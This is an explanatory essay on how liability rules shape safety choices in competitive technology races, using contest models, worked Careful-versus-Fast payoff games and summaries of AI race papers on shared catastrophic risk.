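# Liability rules and the distribution of losses in competitive technology races

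## What is a technology race, and what does a liability rule change in it?

A technology race is a contest in which the first or best developer of a technology takes all or most of a prize. The prize may be a patent, monopoly profits, a lead in the market or, when states compete, a military advantage. Aircraft makers raced to build the first jet airliner, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build the hydrogen bomb, and the leading AI companies are now racing to build more capable models. Some of these technologies can do great harm when they fail, and racing leaves developers less time to find out how they might fail.

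Without any law to assign the loss, it falls on the people harmed, such as passengers, patients or neighbors. A liability rule determines who must pay for harm and under what conditions, so it can move the loss to the firm that caused it, to a whole industry or to the state. Economists care about these rules mostly because a firm that expects to pay for a crash has a reason to prevent one. It is much less clear whether that reason is strong enough when prevention takes time and a rival is close behind.

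### Racing for a prize

Economists treat a race as one kind of contest. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents spend effort or money to win a prize, and its examples run from elections and lawsuits to wars and patent races. The main tool for studying them is the contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' efforts or speeds into their chances of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock supplied the most common one. If two firms put in efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, firm $i$ wins with probability

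$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2}.$$

A firm that puts in 3 against a rival's 2 therefore wins 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and each unit of effort costs $1 million. Firm 1 expects to make $100x_1/(x_1+x_2) - x_1$ million dollars. It adds effort until one more unit brings in only what it costs, where $100x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2 = 1$. Two identical firms choose the same effort $x$, so $100/(4x) = 1$ and each spends $25 million, a quarter of the prize. Each firm then has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $25 million. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives the general formula for any number of firms.

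The odds would be just as even if both firms spent only $5 million, and each would expect to keep $45 million. But each firm would then have a reason to spend more. Against a rival that spends $5 million, a firm does best by spending about $17 million, which raises its chance of winning to 78 percent and its expected profit to about $60 million. The rival's expected profit falls from $45 million to about $17 million. That loss is an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the party has no reason to consider.

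Tullock's formula leaves out timing, which Loury (1979) models in *Market Structure And Innovation*. In his model, each firm finishes at a random date, spending more makes success likelier at any given moment, and the first firm to finish takes the prize. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own success rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates, which is Tullock's formula again. Loury found that as more firms join the race, each one spends less, but the first success arrives sooner on average. He also found waste, both because too many firms enter and because each spends more than would be best for the firms together, ignoring the effect on its rivals' chances. In models of this early type, no firm can pull ahead, since past research has no effect on today's chance of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* deals with races that have leaders and followers,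 where a follower competes only if it has some way to jump ahead.

How hard firms race depends a good deal on what the loser gets. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) compares two extremes in a numerical example with two firms. When the winner takes everything, each firm puts in an effort of 0.1667, about twice the 0.0853 that would be best for the two together. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, each firm puts in only 0.0726, below the joint best of 0.1290, because each hopes the other will do the work.

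Racing can be wasteful, but Belleflamme (2014) notes in *Patent races* that it can also speed up innovation and make success more likely when the contenders try different ideas. He adds that the literature on patent races is mostly theoretical, with few empirical tests, partly because firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival and real patent races are hard to identify.

### Strict liability, negligence and no liability

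Under strict liability, the party that causes harm pays for it however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a required standard, called due care. Under no liability, the victim bears the loss. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, illustrate each rule with an American court case. The strict liability case involves a mouse in a soft-drink bottle. The negligence example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a moderate rear-end collision. Courts mostly handle such design defects under negligence. In the no-liability case, the plaintiff had signed a waiver before an airplane crash.

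The usual economic account of the negligence standard comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In 1947 he proposed that an injurer who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of the two rules, read this as a marginal test, under which an injurer should take more care as long as the additional care costs less than the harm it prevents.

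If courts set the negligence standard at the level of care that costs society least, strict liability and negligence produce the same care. A strictly liable firm pays for its precautions and for any remaining harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the sum, which is that same level. A firm under negligence owes no damages if it meets the standard, so it has no reason to take more care, and if it takes less, it may have to pay for all the harm it causes.

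Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of the dangerous activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave the standard proof for accidents between strangers where only the injurer can affect the risk. Under negligence, for example, a careful driver owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive, and he drives too much. Under strict liability he pays for the accidents that come with the extra miles, so he skips trips that are worth less to him than the harm he expects them to cause.

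Suppose a company makes test flights over a town. A flight with no precautions causes expected harm of 50 to the people below. Precautions costing 10 reduce this to 20, and precautions costing 25 reduce it to 10. The middle option is best because its cost and expected harm total 30, compared with 50 for no precautions and 35 for the more expensive ones. Successive flights are worth 60, 45, 25, 15 and 5 to the company, before any costs.

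| Rule | Care per flight | Flights made | Value of flights | Care plus harm | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 2 | 105 | 60 | 45 |
| Negligence | 10 | 4 | 145 | 120 | 25 |
| No liability | 0 | 5 | 150 | 250 | −100 |

Under strict liability a flight costs the company 30, so it makes only two. Under negligence a careful flight costs it only 10, so it makes four, and the last two are worth less than the combined cost of their care and harm. This matches the ranking in Shavell's first proposition, where strict liability is efficient, negligence comes second and no liability comes last.

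The ranking survives when the injurers are businesses selling in a competitive market and the victims are strangers. Shavell turns his drivers into taxi drivers. Under negligence their fares leave out the cost of the accidents, so people take too many taxis. Competition as such does not upset the result, then. His taxi drivers compete for passengers at a going price, though, and no one of them gets the whole market by arriving first. (Things get worse if the victims' behavior matters too. Shavell shows that no liability rule can then get both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.)

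Shavell argues that the standard of care leaves out the amount of activity because courts would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive, and they are badly placed to do that. He adds that the same problem arises with anything else the standard leaves out. If courts do not look at how much a firm spends on safety research, a firm under a negligence rule will spend too little on it.

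### Who causes the harm, who suffers it and who pays

When a driver injures a pedestrian, the law may make the driver compensate the pedestrian. In a technology race, the firm that causes the harm may also suffer it, along with its competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a technology as the risk of disaster grows. Only the firm in front can trigger the disaster, but both lose all future profits if it happens. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe can start at any of the competing AI labs, and it destroys every lab's stake. Both are cases of shared loss, which is harm that falls on every competitor, whoever caused it.

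No one pays compensation in either model. Firms are careful only to the extent that they expect to be among the victims, and they ignore harm to people outside the industry. Gan makes this point about his benchmark of coordinated labs, which is best for the labs together but not necessarily for society.

A liability rule works on the question of payment. It cannot undo an injury, and it can move money only if there is someone left with money to move. Within those limits lawmakers have a lot of freedom, and the payer need not be the party at fault. Nuclear law in many countries, for instance, directs all claims to the plant operator even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. History has examples of losses coming to rest in at least five places:

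- The winner. De Havilland's Comet became the first jet airliner in service in 1952. Two of them broke up in flight in 1954, and the company lost its lead to Boeing and Douglas.
- Every competitor. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, claim from its makers by market share, without proof of whose pills had done it.
- The losers. Japan had small atomic bomb projects of its own during the Second World War, and in 1945 American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. (This was harm by design, of course, and no accident.)
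- Outsiders. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.
- Taxpayers. In 1990 the US Congress set up payments from public funds for people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests.

Most of these losses were split between more than one party. The Comet's passengers lost their lives, and de Havilland lost its market. Taxpayers' money went to people who were already ill, so both groups bore part of the loss. A loss affects incentives only to the extent that it falls on someone who could have prevented it, and in the last two examples the people who bore the loss could not have done so.

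### What changes when care costs time

In Shavell's model, care costs money, but in a race it also slows a firm down and so makes its rival more likely to win. This is enough to make the standard result fail, even if the firm that causes the harm pays for all of it.

In a simple example, two labs race for a prize of $100 million. A lab that runs a full safety test moves at speed 2, and a lab that skips it moves at speed 3. Under Tullock's formula, the labs have equal chances of winning if they make the same choice, and if only one skips the test, that lab has a 60% chance. Only the winner releases its product. The expected harm from the release is $5 million if the winner tested and $15 million if it did not. Under strict liability, the winner pays for all of the harm. This is winner-only liability, the arrangement in Kim's model of a vaccine race. The example assumes that the test itself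 is free and that the public gains nothing from an earlier release.

A lab with no rival would run the test, since it expects $95 million with the test and $85 million without it. If two labs compete and both test, each expects half of $95 million, or $47.5 million. A lab that skips the test while the other runs it expects 60 percent of $85 million, or $51 million. The lab that tests then expects only $38 million, so it would do better to skip too. Both end up skipping, each expects $42.5 million, and the public gets the more dangerous product. A negligence rule with the test as the standard of care does not prevent this. A lab that tests owes nothing, but if its rival tests, it still expects $51 million from skipping and $50 million from testing.

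Even though the lab pays in full for the harm to the public, it skips the test because it pays nothing for lowering its rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points. That loss costs a rival that tested $9.5 million, but no court awards damages to a firm merely because someone else got to market first. If the lab owed that sum as well, it would run the test.

Whether strict liability fails depends largely on the size of the harm relative to the prize. If skipping the test raised expected harm to $25 million, strict liability would be enough, and each lab would test whatever the other did. So a race weakens the usual incentive but doesn't always overcome it.

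Gan's model adds a second source of loss. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, a gap Gan calls the hazard externality. In principle, damages can close this gap by making a lab pay for the part that falls on others, but labs would still compete to raise their chances of winning.

Competition in ordinary product markets can instead encourage safety. In the simplest model that Daughety and Reinganum describe, the amount of competition has no effect on care. It does matter when safety takes a large investment up front, as with drugs or aircraft, and one effect is that a firm with a safer product takes customers from its rivals. This requires customers to be able to see which product is safer. In a race to be first, a careful firm may have no product to show them until a rival has already won.

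There is some evidence that people behave as if they grasp this. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. A fixed personal taste for risk would not produce that pattern, though the game is stylized.

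Speed also seems to be something a negligence standard would leave out. A court can check whether a lab ran the tests that other labs run. But to find that the lab should have spent eighteen months on a product instead of twelve, the court would have to judge how fast the whole field should move. This is a harder version of Shavell's problem of deciding how many miles someone should drive.

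## How does the choice to cut safety depend on who bears the loss?

In the example of the two labs, the winner paid for all the harm it caused, and both labs skipped the safety test anyway. A slightly more general game shows how firms respond when the loss falls on different parties. Two firms race for a prize worth $V$, and each decides to be Careful or Fast. If they choose alike, each wins with probability 1/2. If only one is Fast, it wins with probability $w > 1/2$. If the winner was Fast, an accident follows with probability $r$ and does harm worth $H$ in total. A Careful winner has no accidents. The only disadvantage of being Careful is the time it takes, and we assume at first that nobody outside the race gains from getting the technology sooner.

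The game is a made-up illustration, but similar models exist. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated strategy. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. That analysis compares the size of the gain with the size of the risk, while the game here holds both fixed and changes only who bears the loss.

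### Four places for the same loss

Suppose the harm falls on outsiders, on both firms in equal halves, on the winner or on the loser. A firm's expected payoff then depends on the two choices as follows:

| Who bears the loss | Both Careful | Fast against a Careful rival | Careful against a Fast rival | Both Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | $V/2$ | $wV$ | $(1-w)V$ | $V/2$ |
| Both firms, half each | $V/2$ | $wV-wrH/2$ | $(1-w)V-wrH/2$ | $V/2-rH/2$ |
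| The winner | $V/2$ | $wV-wrH$ | $(1-w)V$ | $V/2-rH/2$ |
| The loser | $V/2$ | $wV$ | $(1-w)V-wrH$ | $V/2-rH/2$ |

For instance, if the winner pays, a Fast firm facing a Careful rival wins with probability $w$ and then has an accident with probability $r$, so its expected payoff is $wV-wrH$.

Unless the harm falls on outsiders, the two firms together bear all of it. If both are Fast, each then expects to lose $rH/2$ whether they split the loss or the winner or the loser bears it all, because each is equally likely to win. These allocations differ only when one firm is Fast and the other is Careful, but a firm considers those payoffs when deciding whether to depart from a choice both have made.

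To see when Fast pays, take the split loss. Against a Careful rival, a firm that switches from Careful to Fast gains

$$\left(wV-\frac{wrH}{2}\right)-\frac{V}{2}=\left(w-\tfrac12\right)V-\frac{wrH}{2}.$$

Against a Fast rival, it gains

$$\left(\frac{V}{2}-\frac{rH}{2}\right)-\left((1-w)V-\frac{wrH}{2}\right)=\left(w-\tfrac12\right)V-\frac{(1-w)rH}{2}.$$

Speed adds $(w-\tfrac12)V$ to a firm's expected winnings under every allocation, but the allocation determines how much speed adds to the firm's expected losses. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither firm wants to change on its own. Mutual care is therefore an equilibrium if choosing Fast over Careful does not raise a firm's expected payoff against a Careful rival, and mutual haste is one if it does raise that payoff against a Fast rival. The last two columns below use $V=100$, $w=0.9$ and $r=0.2$.

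| Who bears the loss | Fast pays against a Careful rival if | Fast pays against a Fast rival if | Mutual care is an equilibrium | Mutual haste is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | always | always | never | at any $H$ |
| Both firms, half each | $(w-\tfrac12)V>wrH/2$ | $(w-\tfrac12)V>(1-w)rH/2$ | from $H=444$ | up to $H=4{,}000$ |
| The winner | $(w-\tfrac12)V>wrH$ | $(w-\tfrac12)V>rH/2$ | from $H=222$ | up to $H=400$ |
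| The loser | always | always | never | at any $H$ |

With these numbers, speed is worth 40 to a firm before any losses. If outsiders bear the harm, a firm has no losses to subtract, so both firms choose Fast whether an accident would cause 10 or 10 million in harm. They also have no joint reason to slow down, since each expects 50 whether both are Careful or both are Fast.

Making the winner pay discourages cutting safety more than splitting the loss does, although the firms pay the same total. Against a Careful rival, a firm that speeds up raises the chance of an accident from zero to 18 percent. It bears all of that expected harm if the winner pays, but only half if the firms split the loss. The other half falls on the rival, which is Gan's hazard externality again, so the harm must be twice as large to deter the firm.

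The gap is much wider against a Fast rival. If the winner pays, a firm that slows down alone saves its entire expected liability of $0.1H$, because a Careful winner has no accidents and a loser owes nothing. If the firms split the loss, the Careful firm still pays half of every accident, and its rival still wins nine times out of ten. Slowing down then cuts the chance of an accident only from 20 percent to 18 percent, and the firm saves half of the drop in expected harm, or $0.01H$. So the harm must reach 4,000, forty times the prize, before a split loss rules out both firms going Fast.

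The outcome is worst when the loser of the race bears the loss. Against a Fast rival, a firm gains $(w-\tfrac12)(V+rH)$ by also being Fast, which rises from 48 when $H$ is 100 to 120 when $H$ is 1,000. A more dangerous technology gives each firm more reason to be Fast, because only winning protects it from the loss. With $H$ at 1,000, both firms choose Fast and each expects to lose 50, when each could have expected to gain 50 if both had been Careful. States that fear a rival's new weapon are in roughly this position.

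All these thresholds hold only if the firms can pay what they owe. A firm that wins a prize of 100 but owes 400 needs other assets to cover the difference, and many firms would go bankrupt before paying in full.

### When speed decides everything

A split loss gets weaker as speed becomes more decisive. Mutual haste survives up to a harm of

$$H=\frac{(2w-1)V}{(1-w)r},$$

which is 9,000 when $w$ is 0.95 and 49,000 when $w$ is 0.99. As $w$ approaches 1, the threshold rises without limit. A Careful firm then has no chance against a Fast one, so its restraint does nothing to prevent the accident, and it pays its half either way. The shared loss drops out of the comparison, as it also does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If the winner pays, by contrast, mutual haste stops being an equilibrium at 500 even when speed guarantees victory.

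*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a technology stronger in the contest, but the least restricted technology alone determines the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone. It is always an equilibrium for all players to choose the loosest possible restrictions, because a player that tightens its own while the others don't lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. If strength is decisive enough in the contest, this is the only equilibrium, even when every player cares very little about winning compared with surviving.

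Mutual care holds up better in the two-choice game than in Polborn's model. Under a split loss, it remains an equilibrium at any harm above 500, even with $w$ equal to 1, because a firm with only two choices must take on the whole accident risk to get ahead of a Careful rival. Polborn's players can loosen their restrictions slightly, which adds hardly any risk but is enough to win when strength is decisive. Real developers probably have more than two choices, so the simple game may make mutual care look more stable than it is.

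A shared loss can also keep firms in a race with a negative expected payoff. When $H$ is 1,000 and the loss is split, two Fast firms each expect to lose 50, yet neither gains by slowing down alone. This cannot happen if the winner pays, because both firms then choose Fast only if $rH$ is less than $(2w-1)V$, which means the prize is always worth more than the expected damages. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds something similar when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

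### Two equilibria at the same harm

When the loss is split, the firms could either both take care or both rush if the harm is between 444 and 4,000. When the winner pays, this range is 222 to 400. Within these ranges, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the payoffs alone don't determine the outcome.

When the loss is split and $H$ is 1,000, two Careful firms expect 50 each and two Fast firms expect −50 each. If only one is Fast, it expects 0 and the Careful firm expects −80. So a firm does best to be Careful if it expects its rival to be Careful (50 rather than 0), and Fast if it expects its rival to be Fast (−50 rather than −80). This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. When $H$ is below 444, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by being Fast whatever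 the other does, though both would prefer that both were Careful.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the condition that a company should cooperate if, given its belief about the other company, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. If a firm in this game believes that its rival will be Careful with probability $p$, it expects $50p-80(1-p)$ from being Careful and $-50(1-p)$ from being Fast, so being Careful is better if $p$ is above 37.5 percent. This required level of trust falls as the harm grows, from 87.5 percent when $H$ is 500 to 12.5 percent when $H$ is 2,000. If the winner paid for the harm, a firm facing a harm of 1,000 would not need to trust its rival to be Careful.

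Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. They argue that liability helps with two of them, a low gain from cutting corners while the other company is careful and a high loss when both cut corners. A third factor is that a company should not lose much if it is careful and the other is not. Splitting losses weakens this factor, because the careful firm has to help pay for its rival's accidents, which makes being careful alone riskier. Against a Fast rival, the Careful firm expects 10 if the winner pays but −80 if the firms split a loss of 1,000.

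Still, a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse. For example, reliable information about the rival's testing could be enough to get both firms to be Careful at a harm of 1,000. It would not help at a harm of 300 under a split loss, because a firm that knew its rival was Careful would still do better to be Fast.

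The same pattern appears when the race unfolds over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. The model compares flat-out racing with pacing, in which the firms keep level with safety research when they are tied, and a firm that has pulled ahead may pause to let safety research or its rival catch up. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. Among these, only racing is possible when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing is possible when it is high. Faster safety research favors pacing but doesn't necessarily eliminate racing, even when safety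 research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

In that model, a disaster makes the firms lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh remark that if firms also took some of society's losses into account, pacing would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer cases in which the firms always race. Liability is one way to make firms take those losses into account.

### When the public gains from speed

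We have assumed so far that nobody benefits from an earlier arrival, which makes mutual care best for society at any level of harm. But a cancer drug that arrives a year sooner saves lives. Suppose the public gains 100 if the winner was Fast, and the firms cannot charge for any of that gain. With $r$ still at 0.2, haste is then better for society as long as the harm is below 500.

The public would want a fast race when the harm is below 500 and a careful one when it is above 500. If the winner pays, mutual care is the only equilibrium at harms between 400 and 500, so the rule slows the race when the public would want speed. If the firms split the loss, haste can persist at harms from 500 up to 4,000, even though the public would want care. If outsiders bear the loss, the firms' choice happens to match what the public would want below 500, although the people who get hurt may not be the people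 who gain.

The choice to cut safety also depends on who gains from speed. *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, by Baumann and Heine, models a patent race in which the winner charges customers the full value of the product and pays damages if it harms them. An early product is worth more because everyone discounts the future, but rushed development costs more and leaves more defects undetected. A single firm that pays exactly the harm it causes picks the pace that is best for society. With two or more firms, damages equal to the harm are too low, because each firm ignores the profits its rivals lose when it speeds up. The best damages then exceed the harm, and the excess grows with the number of firms. Similarly, in the small game, when the actual harm is 100, a winner must owe at least 222 for mutual care to be an equilibrium, and more than 400 for mutual haste to stop being one.

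The case for extra damages weakens if firms can't collect the whole benefit of their work. Baumann and Heine concede that innovations that make later research cheaper for others may justify lower damages. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race for supremacy in AI, goes further by identifying conditions in long races under which society does better to promote risk-taking than to insist on safety rules. Such conditions exist whether the setbacks hit one developer or all of them.

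Competition can make firms deploy too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares rival firms with firms that maximize their joint profit. The advantage of moving first can lead rivals to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are alike. But rivals may also hold back to learn from each other's experience. Rivals can deploy too early even when their joint interest matches society's, as it does in the small game under a split loss when speed has no public value.

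### Who can cause the disaster

In the game above, a firm that loses the race does no harm. This assumption fits drugs and aircraft, which are dangerous mainly once people use them. It fits a virus laboratory less well, because an experiment there can cause harm long before any firm has won.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work through both possibilities. Their players buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between safety and performance. With the price of compute written as $c$, player $i$ expects

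$$u_i=\sigma_i q_i-\Big(1-\sum_j \sigma_j q_j\Big)d_i-c\,(X_{s,i}+X_{p,i}).$$

Here $q_i$ is player $i$'s chance of winning, which equals its share of total performance, as in Tullock's formula, and $\sigma_i$ is the probability that no disaster occurs if player $i$ wins. The player receives a prize worth 1 only if it wins and no disaster occurs. The middle term is the overall chance of a disaster times $d_i$, the loss player $i$ bears from a disaster. The last term is the player's spending on compute for safety, $X_{s,i}$, and for performance, $X_{p,i}$.

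Let $s_i$ be the odds that player $i$'s own technology is safe, so that odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance. If every developer can cause a disaster, all of them must avoid one, and

$$\sigma_i=\prod_j \frac{s_j}{1+s_j}$$

whoever wins. If only the winner can cause a disaster, then

$$\sigma_i=\frac{s_i}{1+s_i}.$$

The two cases differ in who can start the disaster, but every player bears the loss $d_i$ in both. Even the case with a dangerous winner therefore involves a shared loss rather than winner-only liability.

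Suppose two labs are equally likely to win and each is 90 percent safe. The chance of avoiding disaster is 81 percent if either lab can cause one and 90 percent if only the winner can. If one lab improves its own safety to 95 percent, these figures rise to 85.5 and 92.5 percent. The improvement helps the group more if either lab can cause a disaster, because it then reduces the risk even if the lab that made it loses.

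The same change makes mutual haste much easier to deter under the split loss in the two-choice game. Suppose each Fast firm causes an accident with probability 0.2 whether or not it wins, and the total harm is $H$ even if both have accidents. Two Fast firms then face a 36 percent chance of at least one accident, and a firm that slows down alone cuts this to 20 percent. When only the winner was dangerous, slowing down alone cut the risk by two percentage points at most. Mutual haste now stops being an equilibrium at a harm of 500 rather than 4,000, and mutual care becomes one at 400. Even if speed guaranteed victory, mutual haste would stop being an equilibrium at 625. Mutual haste therefore survives high levels of harm under a shared loss largely because of the assumption that losers are harmless.

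Jensen and colleagues use their model to study how the price of compute affects safety. They could not solve the model by hand, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tried. The results depend heavily on $\theta$, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

They report two results that hold whoever can cause the disaster. The first is that when the players are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly safety and performance respond to additional compute. A higher price leads players to cut back on both safety and performance, which helps only if growing performance was making safety harder faster than safety spending could compensate. The second is that a large enough subsidy to a single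 player brings the chance of disaster close to zero, provided that the players would lose something in a disaster, because the favored player gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise that chance.

When one player gets more performance out of the same compute, the better player to subsidize for safety can depend on whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can. If every developer can and $\theta$ is low, subsidizing the stronger player is worse for safety than subsidizing its rival, because the rival falls further behind and cuts corners. If $\theta$ is high enough, subsidizing the stronger player is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the stronger player is better whenever $\theta$ is above −1, which includes every case where higher performance makes safety harder. This is probably because a lagging player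 that cuts corners does little damage if it seldom wins.

Suppose one player thinks safety is much harder than the other does. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more worried player is safer, provided their beliefs are far enough apart. This does not always hold if every developer can cause one. Helping the worried player win keeps the careless player's technology out of use, but this gives little protection if the careless player can cause a disaster in its own laboratory.

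Liability would raise $d_i$ for whoever had to pay damages, so the closest comparison is between players who expect different losses from a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found that it is often safer to subsidize the player with less to lose. A subsidy to the more cautious player, who has more to lose, can push its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the cautious player may be unable to make up for the extra danger. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the cautious player gives up less safety to compete. In one of their examples, one player loses twice as much from a disaster as the other. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the player with less to lose is safer at every value of $\theta$ they show. If only the winner can cause one, it is safer only when $\theta$ is moderately high.

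## Why can a loss shared by everyone fail to slow a race?

In the two-choice game, a disaster that would ruin every competitor gave firms only a weak reason to be careful, and it gave no reason to a firm whose rival was rushing and sure to win. Economists who model races toward catastrophe disagree about how general this result is. In some of their models, the size of the shared loss does not affect when anyone deploys, while in others a large enough loss stops the race.

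In the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Team $i$ has a capability $x_i$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $x_i-s_i$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster, which sets every team's payoff to zero. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ measures the enmity between teams.

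Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the stronger one leads by 0.2. The weaker team can overtake only if its safety is more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety $s$, overtaking is worth almost $s-0.2$ to the weaker team, and staying behind is worth $s(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the level of enmity. With full enmity ($\mu=1$), staying behind is worth nothing, so the weaker team overtakes whenever $s$ is above 0.2. The highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is therefore 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. That level rises to 0.4 when $\mu$ is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe when $\mu$ is 0.2 or below.

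Under full enmity, the weaker team considers losing as bad as disaster, so the risk of disaster doesn't deter it. This preference is extreme. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a bomb that might explode the oceans. Compton went ahead after calculations put the risk at slightly less than three in a million. The model also assumes that the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption and finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more.

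### How the danger cancels out

A shared disaster can fail to deter even competitors who would much rather lose than see it happen. David Tan, a finance scholar, argues this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth $V$ at a cost of $I$. It works safely with probability $\pi$, and if it fails, each state loses $D$. The state that deploys first, called the leader, expects

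$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,$$

where $S$ is the share of the AGI's value that goes to the other state, the follower. The follower expects

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

Both states face the same expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once $V$ exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi},$$

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain $D$.

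Two other thresholds do. Leading has a positive expected payoff only if $V$ exceeds the survival threshold,

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

A planner who cares about both states equally adds their payoffs and so counts the disaster twice. The planner would deploy only above

$$V_{social}=\frac{I+2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With $I=10$, $\pi=0.8$ and nothing for the follower ($S=0$), the thresholds are as follows:

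| Loss to each state, $D$ | Preemption | Survival | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Suppose $D$ is 100 and the AGI is worth 30. The leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each state would rather deploy, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds, here 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region. It doesn't make the states deploy any sooner, but more of their deployments have a negative expected payoff.

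Tan's proposition about this widening has a sign error. He states that $V_P-V_S$ increases with $D$, but in the table that difference falls from −25 to −250, so the gap that grows is $V_S-V_P$. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, which depends only on the second gap.

### Would a penalty of twice the loss be enough?

Liability can break the cancellation because only the deployer pays it. Suppose the leader owes a regulator an additional sum $P$ if its AGI fails. With $S=0$, the preemption threshold becomes

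$$\frac{I+(1-\pi)P}{\pi}.$$

Setting $P$ to $2D$, or 200 in the example, raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the same as the planner's. Tan calls this the double liability rule and concludes that it eliminates the suicide region.

The rule brings deployment into line with the planner's threshold, but it doesn't eliminate the suicide region as he first defines it. At a value of 62.5, the leader's expected payoff is $50-60-10=-20$, and it deploys only because following would also leave it with a loss of 20. It doesn't break even until the AGI is worth 87.5, so between 62.5 and 87.5 it still deploys at an expected loss. The penalty has moved both ends of this range up by 50 without changing its width.

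An ordinary damages claim would work better. Suppose the leader pays the follower 100, the amount the follower lost, if the AGI fails. The follower then expects zero, and the leader expects $\pi V-2(1-\pi)D-I$, which equals the planner's total. The leader now deploys above 62.5, which is also where it breaks even, so the suicide region is gone. The payment is half the size of Tan's penalty, but it is enough because it also makes waiting more attractive. It works only if, after the disaster, there is still a court to order the payment and the deployer can still make it.

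Both sums also leave out harm to anyone outside the race. If a failure also did 300 of harm to outsiders, the total harm would be 500 rather than 200. A planner who counted everyone would wait until the AGI was worth 137.5, and the penalty would have to be 500.

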